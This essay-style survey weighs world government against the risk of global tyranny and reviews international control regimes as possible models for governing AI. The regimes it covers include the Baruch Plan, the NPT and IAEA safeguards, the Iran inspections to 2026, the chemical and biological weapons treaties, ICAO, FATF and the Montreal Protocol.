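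According to Fang, Kant hoped that states would improve because their citizens learned from discussing public affairs. The affairs of a world state would be too remote from people's lives to hold their interest. A king who fears his neighbours also has to leave his subjects some freedom, because he needs a productive economy. A world ruler would have no foreign rivals and so would not face this pressure.

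If Kleingeld is right, supporters of world government can answer Kant's objection by proposing a federation that states join freely. On Fang's reading, this answer fails because the danger comes from the state's size and lack of rivals. Separating the power to make laws from the power to carry them out would satisfy Kant's formal test for a republic, but it would not make distant politics interesting to citizens or give the state a rival.

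In an essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin expresses a similar fear, although Somin favours free trade and largely open borders and dislikes nationalism. Somin argues that a world government would leave people with nowhere to emigrate. Emigration has saved millions of people from bad governments, and the possibility of it gives governments a reason to treat people and businesses well. Voting would be a poor substitute, because one vote among billions would hardly ever matter and voters would have little reason to learn how the whole world is governed.

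Somin illustrates the danger with a hypothetical democratic world government that has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship in any given year. Over a century, the total risk would be about 63%, not the 37% Somin gives, which is the chance that the democracy survives all hundred years (0.99¹⁰⁰). The correction strengthens Somin's case, but the 1% is only an assumption, and the risk might well fall as the institutions became established.

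A global dictatorship could also last longer than any before it. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the example of freer and richer neighbours helped to bring down communism in Eastern Europe. A totalitarian world state would face neither threat. Somin draws on the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that new technology could remove such a regime's remaining weaknesses by lengthening the rulers' lives, helping them screen successors for loyalty and making coups easier to detect. Somin thinks global totalitarianism would be much less likely than not, even a century or two after a world government was created, but considers the outcome so bad that a small chance should count heavily. The surveillance that Bostrom argues might save a vulnerable world is also what a tyrant would need to make resistance hopeless.

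Supporters usually answer that a world government would be federal and would follow the principle of subsidiarity, leaving each decision to the lowest level able to handle it. Somin replies that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, often during crises. An authority created to prevent catastrophes could often cite a crisis to justify expanding its power. Wendt answers instead that the present system is already despotic towards foreigners. Civilians whom American forces killed in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq had no say over the American government. That is a fair criticism of sovereignty, but it does not show that a world state would remain accountable. Wendt also expects a despotic world state to be unstable because its subjects would keep struggling for recognition. This offers little reassurance if Caplan is right about how long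 such a regime could suppress them.

Koenig-Archibugi tested the fear of tyranny by using machine learning to find which economic, cultural and social conditions best predict whether a democracy survives, based on 120 years of records from most of the world's countries. Koenig-Archibugi then applied the models to an imaginary country with the whole world's inequality, religions, languages and other characteristics. Its predicted chance of staying democratic in the long run was rather high, and about the same as the average for countries that have been democratic at some point since 1900.

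This is good evidence against the claim that humanity is too diverse or unequal for democracy, but it isn't conclusive, because every country in the data had neighbours. If foreign rivals and the chance to emigrate help restrain governments, as Somin and Kant, in Fang's reading, both suppose, no statistical model of existing countries can show what would happen without them. The collapse of democracy would also do far more harm under a world government, because there would be no other countries to shelter refugees and set an example.

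### Do the dangers require it?

A world government might be unnecessary even if it were feasible and fairly safe. Somin points out that a handful of major powers produce most greenhouse gases and own most banks, so they could deal with climate change or a financial crisis by agreement among themselves, with less free-riding than in a large group. This argument applies reasonably well to frontier AI while a few companies in two countries lead the field, but less well to open-weight models, which many more developers could release.

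Lerner (2018), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, treats global governance itself as a danger. Lerner, a law professor, thinks people move too easily from "global threat" to "global solution", even though threats as different as asteroids, pandemics and AI may need different responses. A single authority may fall into groupthink, while separate states can try several approaches and serve as backups when one fails. States also have clearer political accountability. Lerner's greatest fear is a global sovereign with modern technology and a crusading faith that it must save mankind.

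Backups help when only one attempt has to succeed, which Barrett calls a single-best-effort problem. In a weakest-link problem, everyone has to succeed, so each additional decision-maker adds another chance of failure. Lerner's argument is therefore persuasive about research but much less so about containment.

Dufek argues in *Why a World State is Unavoidable in Planetary Defence* that even asteroid defence, which one capable country might seem able to provide for everybody, needs a global authority with legitimate coercive powers. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that without trusted global institutions, a system for deflecting asteroids would increase the danger to humanity. A coercive world authority is one possible answer to that distrust. The political scientist Daniel Deudney has proposed another for nuclear weapons, in which states would accept mutual restraints so that nobody could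 use the most destructive weapons without the agreement of several separate authorities. As Jebari and Adler describe it, this would end the anarchy between states without concentrating force in one place. It might also suit dangerous AI systems, provided that nobody could bypass the separate authorities by building another AI system.

### What the public says

Both supporters and opponents of world government have tended to assume that the public is against it. Ghassim and Pauli tested this assumption by surveying more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. They randomly divided respondents into groups and asked each group about a different version of the proposal. One version gave no details. Another described a democratic world government that would represent people through free and fair elections or other kinds of participation. A third described a world government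 with "the right and the power" to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, leaving other matters to national governments. A fourth combined the second and third.

| Version of world government | Support, each country counted equally | Support, countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Focused on global issues | 66% | 69% |
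| Democratic and focused on global issues | 69% | 72% |

In 2021 the survey asked some groups about a world government to deal with COVID-19 instead, and the results were similar. Respondents were randomly assigned to a version of the question, so the differences in support come from the wording and not from differences between the groups. The population-weighted figures warrant more caution because China and India account for about two-thirds of the weight but supplied only about 2,300 of the respondents.

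The United States was the exception. Most Americans who answered opposed each version, from 55% against the democratic, issue-focused one to 70% against the one without details. Nearly a third of the American sample gave no answer, compared with 1% or less in most other countries. Support for the combined version was also fairly low in Russia, at 56%. It ranged from 75% to 82% in seven countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and South Korea. In general, people in poorer, weaker and less free countries were more supportive.

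These answers are good evidence that most people do not immediately reject the idea, but much weaker evidence about whether they would consent to an actual world government. No version of the question mentioned a world tax, a world army or the possibility that one's own country might lose an important vote. The scale had no neutral option, so people with weak opinions had to choose a side or skip the question. If a favourable description can add about twenty points, a list of drawbacks might well subtract as many, but Ghassim and Pauli did not test one. The online samples also overrepresented people with internet access. Koenig-Archibugi, who welcomes the findings, grants that many respondents might change their minds after thinking through the implications.

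National governments would also have to consent. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people in less free countries may support a world government because they hope it would give them rights that their own rulers deny them, which is a good reason for those rulers to refuse. In the United States, public support may depend heavily on wording. Other surveys have found that most Americans favor a "supranational organization" that could make binding decisions on global challenges, even though most Americans in this experiment opposed a world government with much the same role.

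## What happened when states tried to put nuclear technology under international control?

In June 1946 the United States offered to put its atomic industry under an international authority and eventually to give up its bombs. The authority would have had more power than any UN agency has today. The Soviet Union rejected the offer, and both countries went on building weapons. In 1957 states created a much weaker body, the IAEA, which inspects nuclear plants but owns none of them and cannot force a state to admit its inspectors.

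### An authority that would own the uranium

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) begins in 1944, before the bomb was finished, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to open talks with the Soviet Union about international control. That September two senior American science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years. In January 1946 the UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission, with Soviet agreement. To prepare an American position, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired a committee, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, led its technical consultants. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was the main author of the consultants' report, which appeared in March.

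The consultants concluded that inspection alone would fail. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended, and the government might change its mind after they left. States would compete to own as many of these plants as the rules allowed. Policing a whole industry would take many inspectors, who would be unwelcome nearly everywhere. Only able scientists could recognise a new way of making a bomb, and few of them would want the job. The consultants held that the agency had to be "in the very forefront of technical competence" (Summerscales, *The Race to Nonproliferation*, 2026).

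The Acheson-Lilienthal report therefore proposed that states give up the dangerous activities. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own and operate the world's uranium and thorium mines, the refineries, and the plants that could produce bomb material. It would do its own research, including on explosives, and supply fuel in a supposedly harmless form to national power stations, which it would license and inspect. This would have made the inspectors' work much simpler, because any uranium mine in national hands would have been a violation, whatever its owner meant to do with the uranium.

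The authority would have directly controlled one industry but had no army. If it broke down, a government could have seized the plants on its own territory. The consultants wanted to spread the plants among many countries so that no state would end up far ahead of the others if that happened.

Two of the consultants' technical assumptions were wrong. They hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element to make it unusable in bombs. They knew a country could reverse this but thought doing so would take a large industrial effort. Other scientists criticised the idea as soon as the plan was public, and Zaidi and Dafoe say history has not supported it. The consultants also believed that good uranium ore was rare, but according to Summerscales, it had proved too plentiful by the 1950s for anyone to control every mine.

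### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservative opinion trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. His version returned mining and refining to private companies, subject to licences and inspection, and let the international authority own or manage only activities that might endanger world security. The first step would be a survey of uranium resources, and the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Above all, Baruch demanded that violators face swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto it.

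Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, called for a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy them within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would make sure states kept the agreement, but both would answer to the Security Council, where the permanent members would keep their veto.

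The two governments disagreed over whether disarmament or control should come first, and any order would have favored one side because only the United States had the bomb. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium resources while the United States still had bombs. If the Americans then abandoned the process, they would keep both the bombs and the information. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that Washington was asking the Russians to show their only two cards, their scientific progress and their uranium, before it decided whether to go on with the game. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its weapons before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not secretly making some.

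The veto caused the loudest argument, though it probably mattered less. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the only serious sanction would be war. The other states could go to war without a Security Council vote, and if they were unwilling to fight, abolishing the veto would not change that. Barrett's requirement that a threat be credible as well as severe applies here. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

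In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the negotiators admitted to a stalemate in May 1948 and suspended their discussions in November 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb that August, four years after the Americans. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

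### Why the talks failed

Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal report but immediately rejected Baruch's version. Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and thought American leaders should have approached Moscow directly at the highest level instead of working through the UN. Wu also criticises the Americans for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and giving too little thought to what the Soviet Union needed.

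The original plan would probably have failed too. It also required foreigners to own and inspect plants on Soviet soil, and it left the United States with its bombs during the transition. Stalin had committed to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspections. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the project. Oppenheimer considered Soviet non-cooperation an essential part of why international control failed.

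American officials were also unwilling to give up much for an agreement. American forces in Europe were shrinking, and many officials saw the bomb as the only way to stop a Soviet invasion. Others thought it gave them diplomatic leverage. Most expected the monopoly to last for many years, partly because General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium. By the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

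Inspection was a deeper obstacle, and would have remained one even if the negotiators had been more sincere. Inspectors who could find a hidden bomb plant anywhere in the Soviet Union would also have learned where its most important industries and bases were, which the US Air Force needed to know. Weaker inspection would have been safer for the Soviets but would not have reassured the Americans. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any arrangement in 1946 could have satisfied both. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it, and think that better staff work or a more tactful negotiator would not have saved the plan. This seems right for 1946, but the obstacle was not permanent, because satellites, seismic stations and air sampling later let each side monitor the other from outside.

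Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from the episode for powerful technologies such as AI. One fairly encouraging lesson is that ideas that would normally look naive can become official policy if a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed, as it did to many people after the Second World War. But support for such ideas may be shallow. Hard-headed officials, whose backing the policy needed, joined idealists in supporting international control, but Baruch's circle dropped the idea once the Soviets rejected Baruch's version of it. Scientists shaped the proposals and public opinion helped advance them, though the public also wrongly believed that the Soviet Union lacked only a single "atomic secret" to build a bomb.

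Several other lessons concern confusion, secrecy and risk. A US military plan of January 1946 assumed the country had 196 atomic bombs when it had about seven, and Truman was visibly shocked to learn in 1947 how small the stockpile was. Officials competed for control of atomic policy, and fights over domestic legislation used up much of the scientists' energy. A workable agreement is hard to reach even with goodwill, and a state that seeks one may lose technology or strategic advantage.

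This is one episode, and historians know far more about the American side than the Soviet one. Zaidi and Dafoe also list differences between the two technologies, most of which make AI look harder to control. Private companies lead AI development, more countries and firms can enter the field, and the dangers are harder to see than those of a weapon that had just destroyed two cities. Once a state has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack, it gains little from more, but the advantage from better AI has no obvious limit.

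### The bargain that followed

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which the United States would share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. The IAEA grew out of this proposal. Eisenhower had wanted it to hold and distribute nuclear material, but in practice it mainly gave advice and carried out inspections. Sharing the technology also helped some countries move towards nuclear weapons. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

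The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which states signed from 1968 and which took effect in 1970, divides its members into two classes. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not help anyone else get them. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from every member, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

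That last promise has no deadline. In effect, the treaty settled the 1946 dispute by putting control first and leaving disarmament for later. The number of warheads has fallen from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but mainly through agreements between Washington and Moscow and unilateral decisions by each, and IAEA inspectors played no part. Many non-nuclear states consider the bargain unfair, but about 190 countries have joined the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel are the main ones that never did. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

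### How safeguards work

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside reactors, or uranium that plants have enriched to contain much more uranium-235. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, 3% to 5% of the uranium in fuel for most power stations, and typically around 90% of the uranium in weapons. IAEA "safeguards" check whether a state has diverted either material.

The state first declares how much nuclear material it has, where it keeps it and how each plant is designed. From then on, each plant keeps accounts much as a bank does. Inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure:

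unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that began with 500 kg of plutonium, received 200 kg and shipped 180 kg should hold 520 kg. If inspectors measure 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. The discrepancy may be due to theft, measurement error or residue in the pipes.

The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also sets a target for how soon it should detect a diversion, based on how quickly the state could turn the material into a weapon.

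| Material | Significant quantity | Traditional target for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | About one month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | About three months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | About one month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | About one year |

Accounting cannot meet these targets at every plant. Suppose a very large plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and the standard error of its annual balance is 1% of that, or 80 kg. If inspectors accept a false alarm in one year out of 20, a loss must reach about 263 kg, or 3.3 times the standard error, before they have a 95% chance of noticing it. That is almost 33 significant quantities. Few countries have a plant this large, but the example shows why the IAEA also watches the material between measurements. Inspectors put numbered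 seals on containers and doors, install cameras, and return to check whether anyone has broken a seal or moved a container.

Inspectors also take samples by wiping a cloth over equipment and walls, and a laboratory measures the uranium or plutonium in the dust. A few particles more highly enriched than the state declared can expose a lie, even years later.

If inspectors find discrepancies, they report them to the director general, who reports to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. The Board can find the state in breach of its obligations and refer it to the UN Security Council. The IAEA can do little more than withdraw technical help and suspend the state's privileges as a member. The Council decides whether to impose sanctions, and its five veto holders are also the five recognised nuclear powers.

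### Forecasts, and two failures

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than 60 years later, nine do: the five recognised powers plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. No country has tested its first nuclear weapon while a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

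The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) failed to detect a large secret weapons programme in Iraq, which was a member throughout the 1980s. Its inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material and reported nothing wrong, but they generally went only to the places Iraq declared. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council discovered the programme, partly in buildings at a site the IAEA had been visiting. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit and sample undeclared locations. About 140 states now apply it, but it is voluntary, so a government that wants to hide a weapons programme can decline to join.

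In North Korea, inspectors did find the problem when their 1992 samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to let them into two suspected waste sites and announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the decision one day before it took effect. A deal with the United States froze its main reactor for eight years. When the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors. It declared itself out of the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council has imposed sanctions repeatedly since then, but North Korea has kept its weapons, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

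Better access and technology might have helped inspectors expose Iraq's nuclear weapons program earlier, but no improvement in inspection would have stopped North Korea, because its government was willing to be caught.

### Iran up to December 2026

Iran is the hardest current case. It accepted tight limits and unusually close inspection in a 2015 agreement with six powers, but the United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the needs of power stations. By June 2025 it had 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026). If all of that was at 60%, it contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

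On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined the bombing. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets.

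Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The IAEA (2025) announced in November that its inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but a new war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities. By September the agency was reporting a period with no inspections in Iran. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that in the following quarter the agency inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. By then the IAEA, which aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within about a month, had been unable to verify Iran's stock for 17 months.

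On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's foreign ministry replied that the American and Israeli attacks had caused the alleged breach. That is a reasonable point about the bombed sites, since a government that expects further strikes has good reason to hide what is left. But it does not answer the whole complaint, because the referral, Iran's first in 20 years, concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which inspectors had been investigating long before the attacks, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

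The 2015 agreement also included a clever answer to Baruch's problem with the veto. Old UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so any permanent member could veto continued relief and none could veto the sanctions' return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in September 2025 to bring six earlier resolutions back into force. Russia and China call the move invalid, which weakens the sanctions in practice, and the sanctions have not got inspectors into the bombed sites. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that members of Iran's parliament were discussing in November 2026 whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

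### How much did the treaty do?

Kennedy's forecast is a poor measure of the treaty's success, because American protection also discouraged states from building nuclear weapons. About 30 countries rely on an American promise to defend them, if necessary with nuclear weapons. This gave West Germany and Japan, which could have built their own, less reason to do so. When South Korea and Taiwan started work towards a bomb in the 1970s, the United States used their dependence on its protection to make them stop. Taiwan was already a member of the NPT, so membership alone had not kept it from starting.

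Cost and political doubts also held countries back. Sweden studied building a bomb for about two decades and gave up in the 1960s, partly because the project would have taken money from its conventional forces. Countries like this might well have stayed non-nuclear without a treaty. The states most determined to have a bomb tended to stay outside the treaty, as India, Pakistan and Israel did, so the members' good record exaggerates its effect.

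Threats and force have a mixed record. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, after years of sanctions and soon after the American invasion of Iraq. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq responded by putting much more effort into the secret programme that inspectors found ten years later. The strikes on Iran wrecked its known enrichment plants, but as a result the agency no longer knew where the uranium was.

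The treaty's own contribution is harder to see but probably substantial. It gave governments reason to believe that their neighbours were not building bombs, which matters if, as Kaplow argues, members comply only as long as others do. It also made secret weapons programmes illegal, which gave allies and suppliers grounds to act against them. Safeguards can also provide evidence of compliance, which military guarantees and threats cannot. When South Africa revealed in 1993 that it had dismantled its bombs, other governments had reason to suspect that it had kept some of the uranium. IAEA inspectors checked years of the enrichment plant's operating records against the remaining stock and found nothing to suggest that South Africa was hiding any.

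## How well have other international regimes for technology and security worked?

The nuclear regime is one of several that people propose as models for AI. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies by outside experts, also covers civil aviation, banking and climate science. The company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, concludes that it is more useful to ask which functions AI governance needs than which institution to copy. That is sensible, because these institutions do very different jobs. For example, inspectors who watch a country destroy its nerve gas need powers that a panel of climate scientists does not.

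### Two bans on weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention have nearly the same requirements, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors. Both ban members from developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons and require them to destroy any they have.

States began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and almost 190 have joined. The treaty has a permanent staff of about four people. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Russia used this procedure in 2022 to accuse the United States and Ukraine of running a biological weapons programme, and the Council rejected its request for an investigation. Members have also promised to send each other yearly reports on their laboratories, but many do not.

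The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. In the early 1970s it set up a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which became part of a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and foreign inspectors had no right to investigate. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989 and revealed how large the programme was, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

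Inspectors might have missed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme. A vaccine factory uses much the same equipment as a weapons plant, and a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large quantity within days, so a state does not need a stockpile that inspectors could count. The United States made a similar argument in 2001 when it rejected a draft inspection agreement after six years of talks, saying that inspectors would fail to catch cheats while learning the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. But even a limited right to visit would have helped at Sverdlovsk. When American scientists got there in the 1990s, they found that most victims of the 1979 anthrax outbreak had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant.

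Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. While a plant destroys weapons, they stay on site, watch in person and on closed-circuit television, and review the records. They also make routine visits to civilian chemical plants. A member that suspects another can request a "challenge inspection", which can begin within 12 hours of notification (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

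Eight states declared chemical weapons stockpiles, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the OPCW has verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000. The United States destroyed its last chemical rocket at a plant in Kentucky in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. Some of the destruction would have happened without the treaty, since Congress had ordered most of the American stockpile destroyed in 1985. But Russia and the United States would have had much less reason to let foreign inspectors watch the work, and smaller states would have had less reason to follow.

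The tonnage covers only what states chose to declare. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after its army killed more than 1,400 people in a sarin attack outside Damascus. According to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*, the Security Council imposed a plan that the United States and Russia had brokered, and an international operation removed 1,308 tonnes of chemical agents. Few disarmament efforts have moved so quickly, especially during a civil war. Syria agreed partly to avoid American airstrikes (Arab News, 2026, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*). The OPCW (2026) confirmed that foreign plants have since destroyed all the declared chemicals that left the country.

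But the Syrian government had kept some of its weapons, and investigators later found that its forces had used sarin and chlorine again. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW team that had been naming the culprits. The OPCW's members then voted by a large majority to let the organisation name them itself, a decision no country could veto. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty no member had received before (Newsday, 2026). The suspension did little more than embarrass the Syrian government, because Russia could still block sanctions in the Security Council.

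The inspectors made real progress only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now believes that more than 100 others may have been involved. By April 2026 its staff had visited 20 of them, and the new government had handed over 34 boxes of documents. The searches turned up rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs that Assad's government had hidden (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Similarly, the Libyan government that replaced Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 declared chemical shells that he had hidden from the OPCW for seven years.

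Russia is an even harder case. The OPCW certified in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, but the next year somebody used a Soviet-designed nerve agent to try to kill a former Russian spy in England. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia had by then lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council, but Wasil found that the OPCW had not opened an official investigation into the American allegation.

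The chemical treaty has clearly done better than the biological one. Inspection is one reason, but other differences between the two cases make its effect hard to isolate. Militaries store chemical weapons by the tonne in special depots, which makes them easier to find and count than bacteria. The chemical treaty also came after the Cold War, when the two largest owners had decided they could manage without these weapons.

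### Airspace and banking

Civil aviation gives countries a strong reason to fix poor safety rules, because their airlines may otherwise be unable to land abroad. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, sets standards for areas such as pilot licences and aircraft maintenance. Its council of 36 states can adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote. An outvoted country may decline to follow the standard, but it must notify ICAO, which informs the other members. Countries are required to accept each other's licences and safety certificates only if these meet the minimum standards.

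The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited its members since 1999. The auditors check whether a government has proper aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines. They publish a score and warn other countries of any serious safety concern. ICAO cannot ground a plane or fine a government, but the United States and the European Union run their own checks and restrict airlines based in countries that fail them.

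Thailand's case shows how international audits and national restrictions work together. An audit by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in early 2015 found serious faults in how the country licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in December the United States barred them from opening new routes there. Thailand, which depends heavily on tourism, created a new regulator and checked its airlines again. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's full safety rating until 2025.

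Worldwide, a passenger's risk of death per boarding fell from about one in 350,000 around 1970 to about one in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022. ICAO deserves some credit, but better engines, radar, training and national regulators probably account for most of the change. Airlines and governments also already wanted safe flights, since a crash is a disaster for the airline's home country. This made ICAO's task easier than persuading governments to give up something they valued.

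The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist finance. Its standards require banks to know who their customers are and governments to prosecute launderers. Countries that earned money from financial secrecy had little reason to adopt these rules. FATF has about 40 members and no founding treaty, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

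Officials from other countries review each country's laws and how well they work. FATF then publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses that have promised to improve and a "black list" of the worst cases. Members should take extra care with transactions involving black-listed countries or, in extreme cases, restrict them. The grey list carries no formal penalty, but banks and investors see it as a warning. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a grey-listed country's capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of its national income.

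Countries do change their laws in response to the lists. FATF named 23 countries and territories on its first blacklist in 2000 and 2001, and had removed all of them by 2006. During its four years on the grey list, Pakistan passed a series of new laws and convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of a militant group, of financing terrorism. In 2022 FATF reported that 76% of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws and rules, up from 36% ten years earlier.

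It is much less clear whether the lists reduce money laundering. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of laundered money, and FATF says that many countries with good laws apply them badly. A government under pressure to leave a list can pass a law more easily than it can jail well-connected criminals. The lists also reflect who runs FATF. Its reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible mark in 2016 for letting people hide who owned companies, but FATF has never listed the country. North Korea has been on the black list for years, and staying there does it little further harm.

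### Ozone and climate

The Montreal Protocol mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam in the 1980s. At first it required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. Members then tightened the limits repeatedly, requiring rich countries to stop nearly all production by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010.

The protocol banned trade in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, and threatened those countries' exports of goods that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, and the loss grew as more countries joined. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, money from a fund that has since paid out more than $4 billion, largely to convert their factories. China and India joined only after other governments had agreed to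 create the fund.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, relies on governments to report their own production and trade each year and has no international inspectors. A committee of member countries looks into failures to comply, usually offering help before any penalty. Scientists can check compliance independently because the chemicals mix into the air and instruments can measure them anywhere. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although no country admitted to making it. Researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

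Within 20 years every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol and the world had phased out more than 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covered, according to Eos' *Setting the Stage for Climate Action Under the Montreal Protocol*. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. In 2016 members extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice* (Zaelke, 2026) cites the extension as evidence that governments can act quickly on some climate pollutants.

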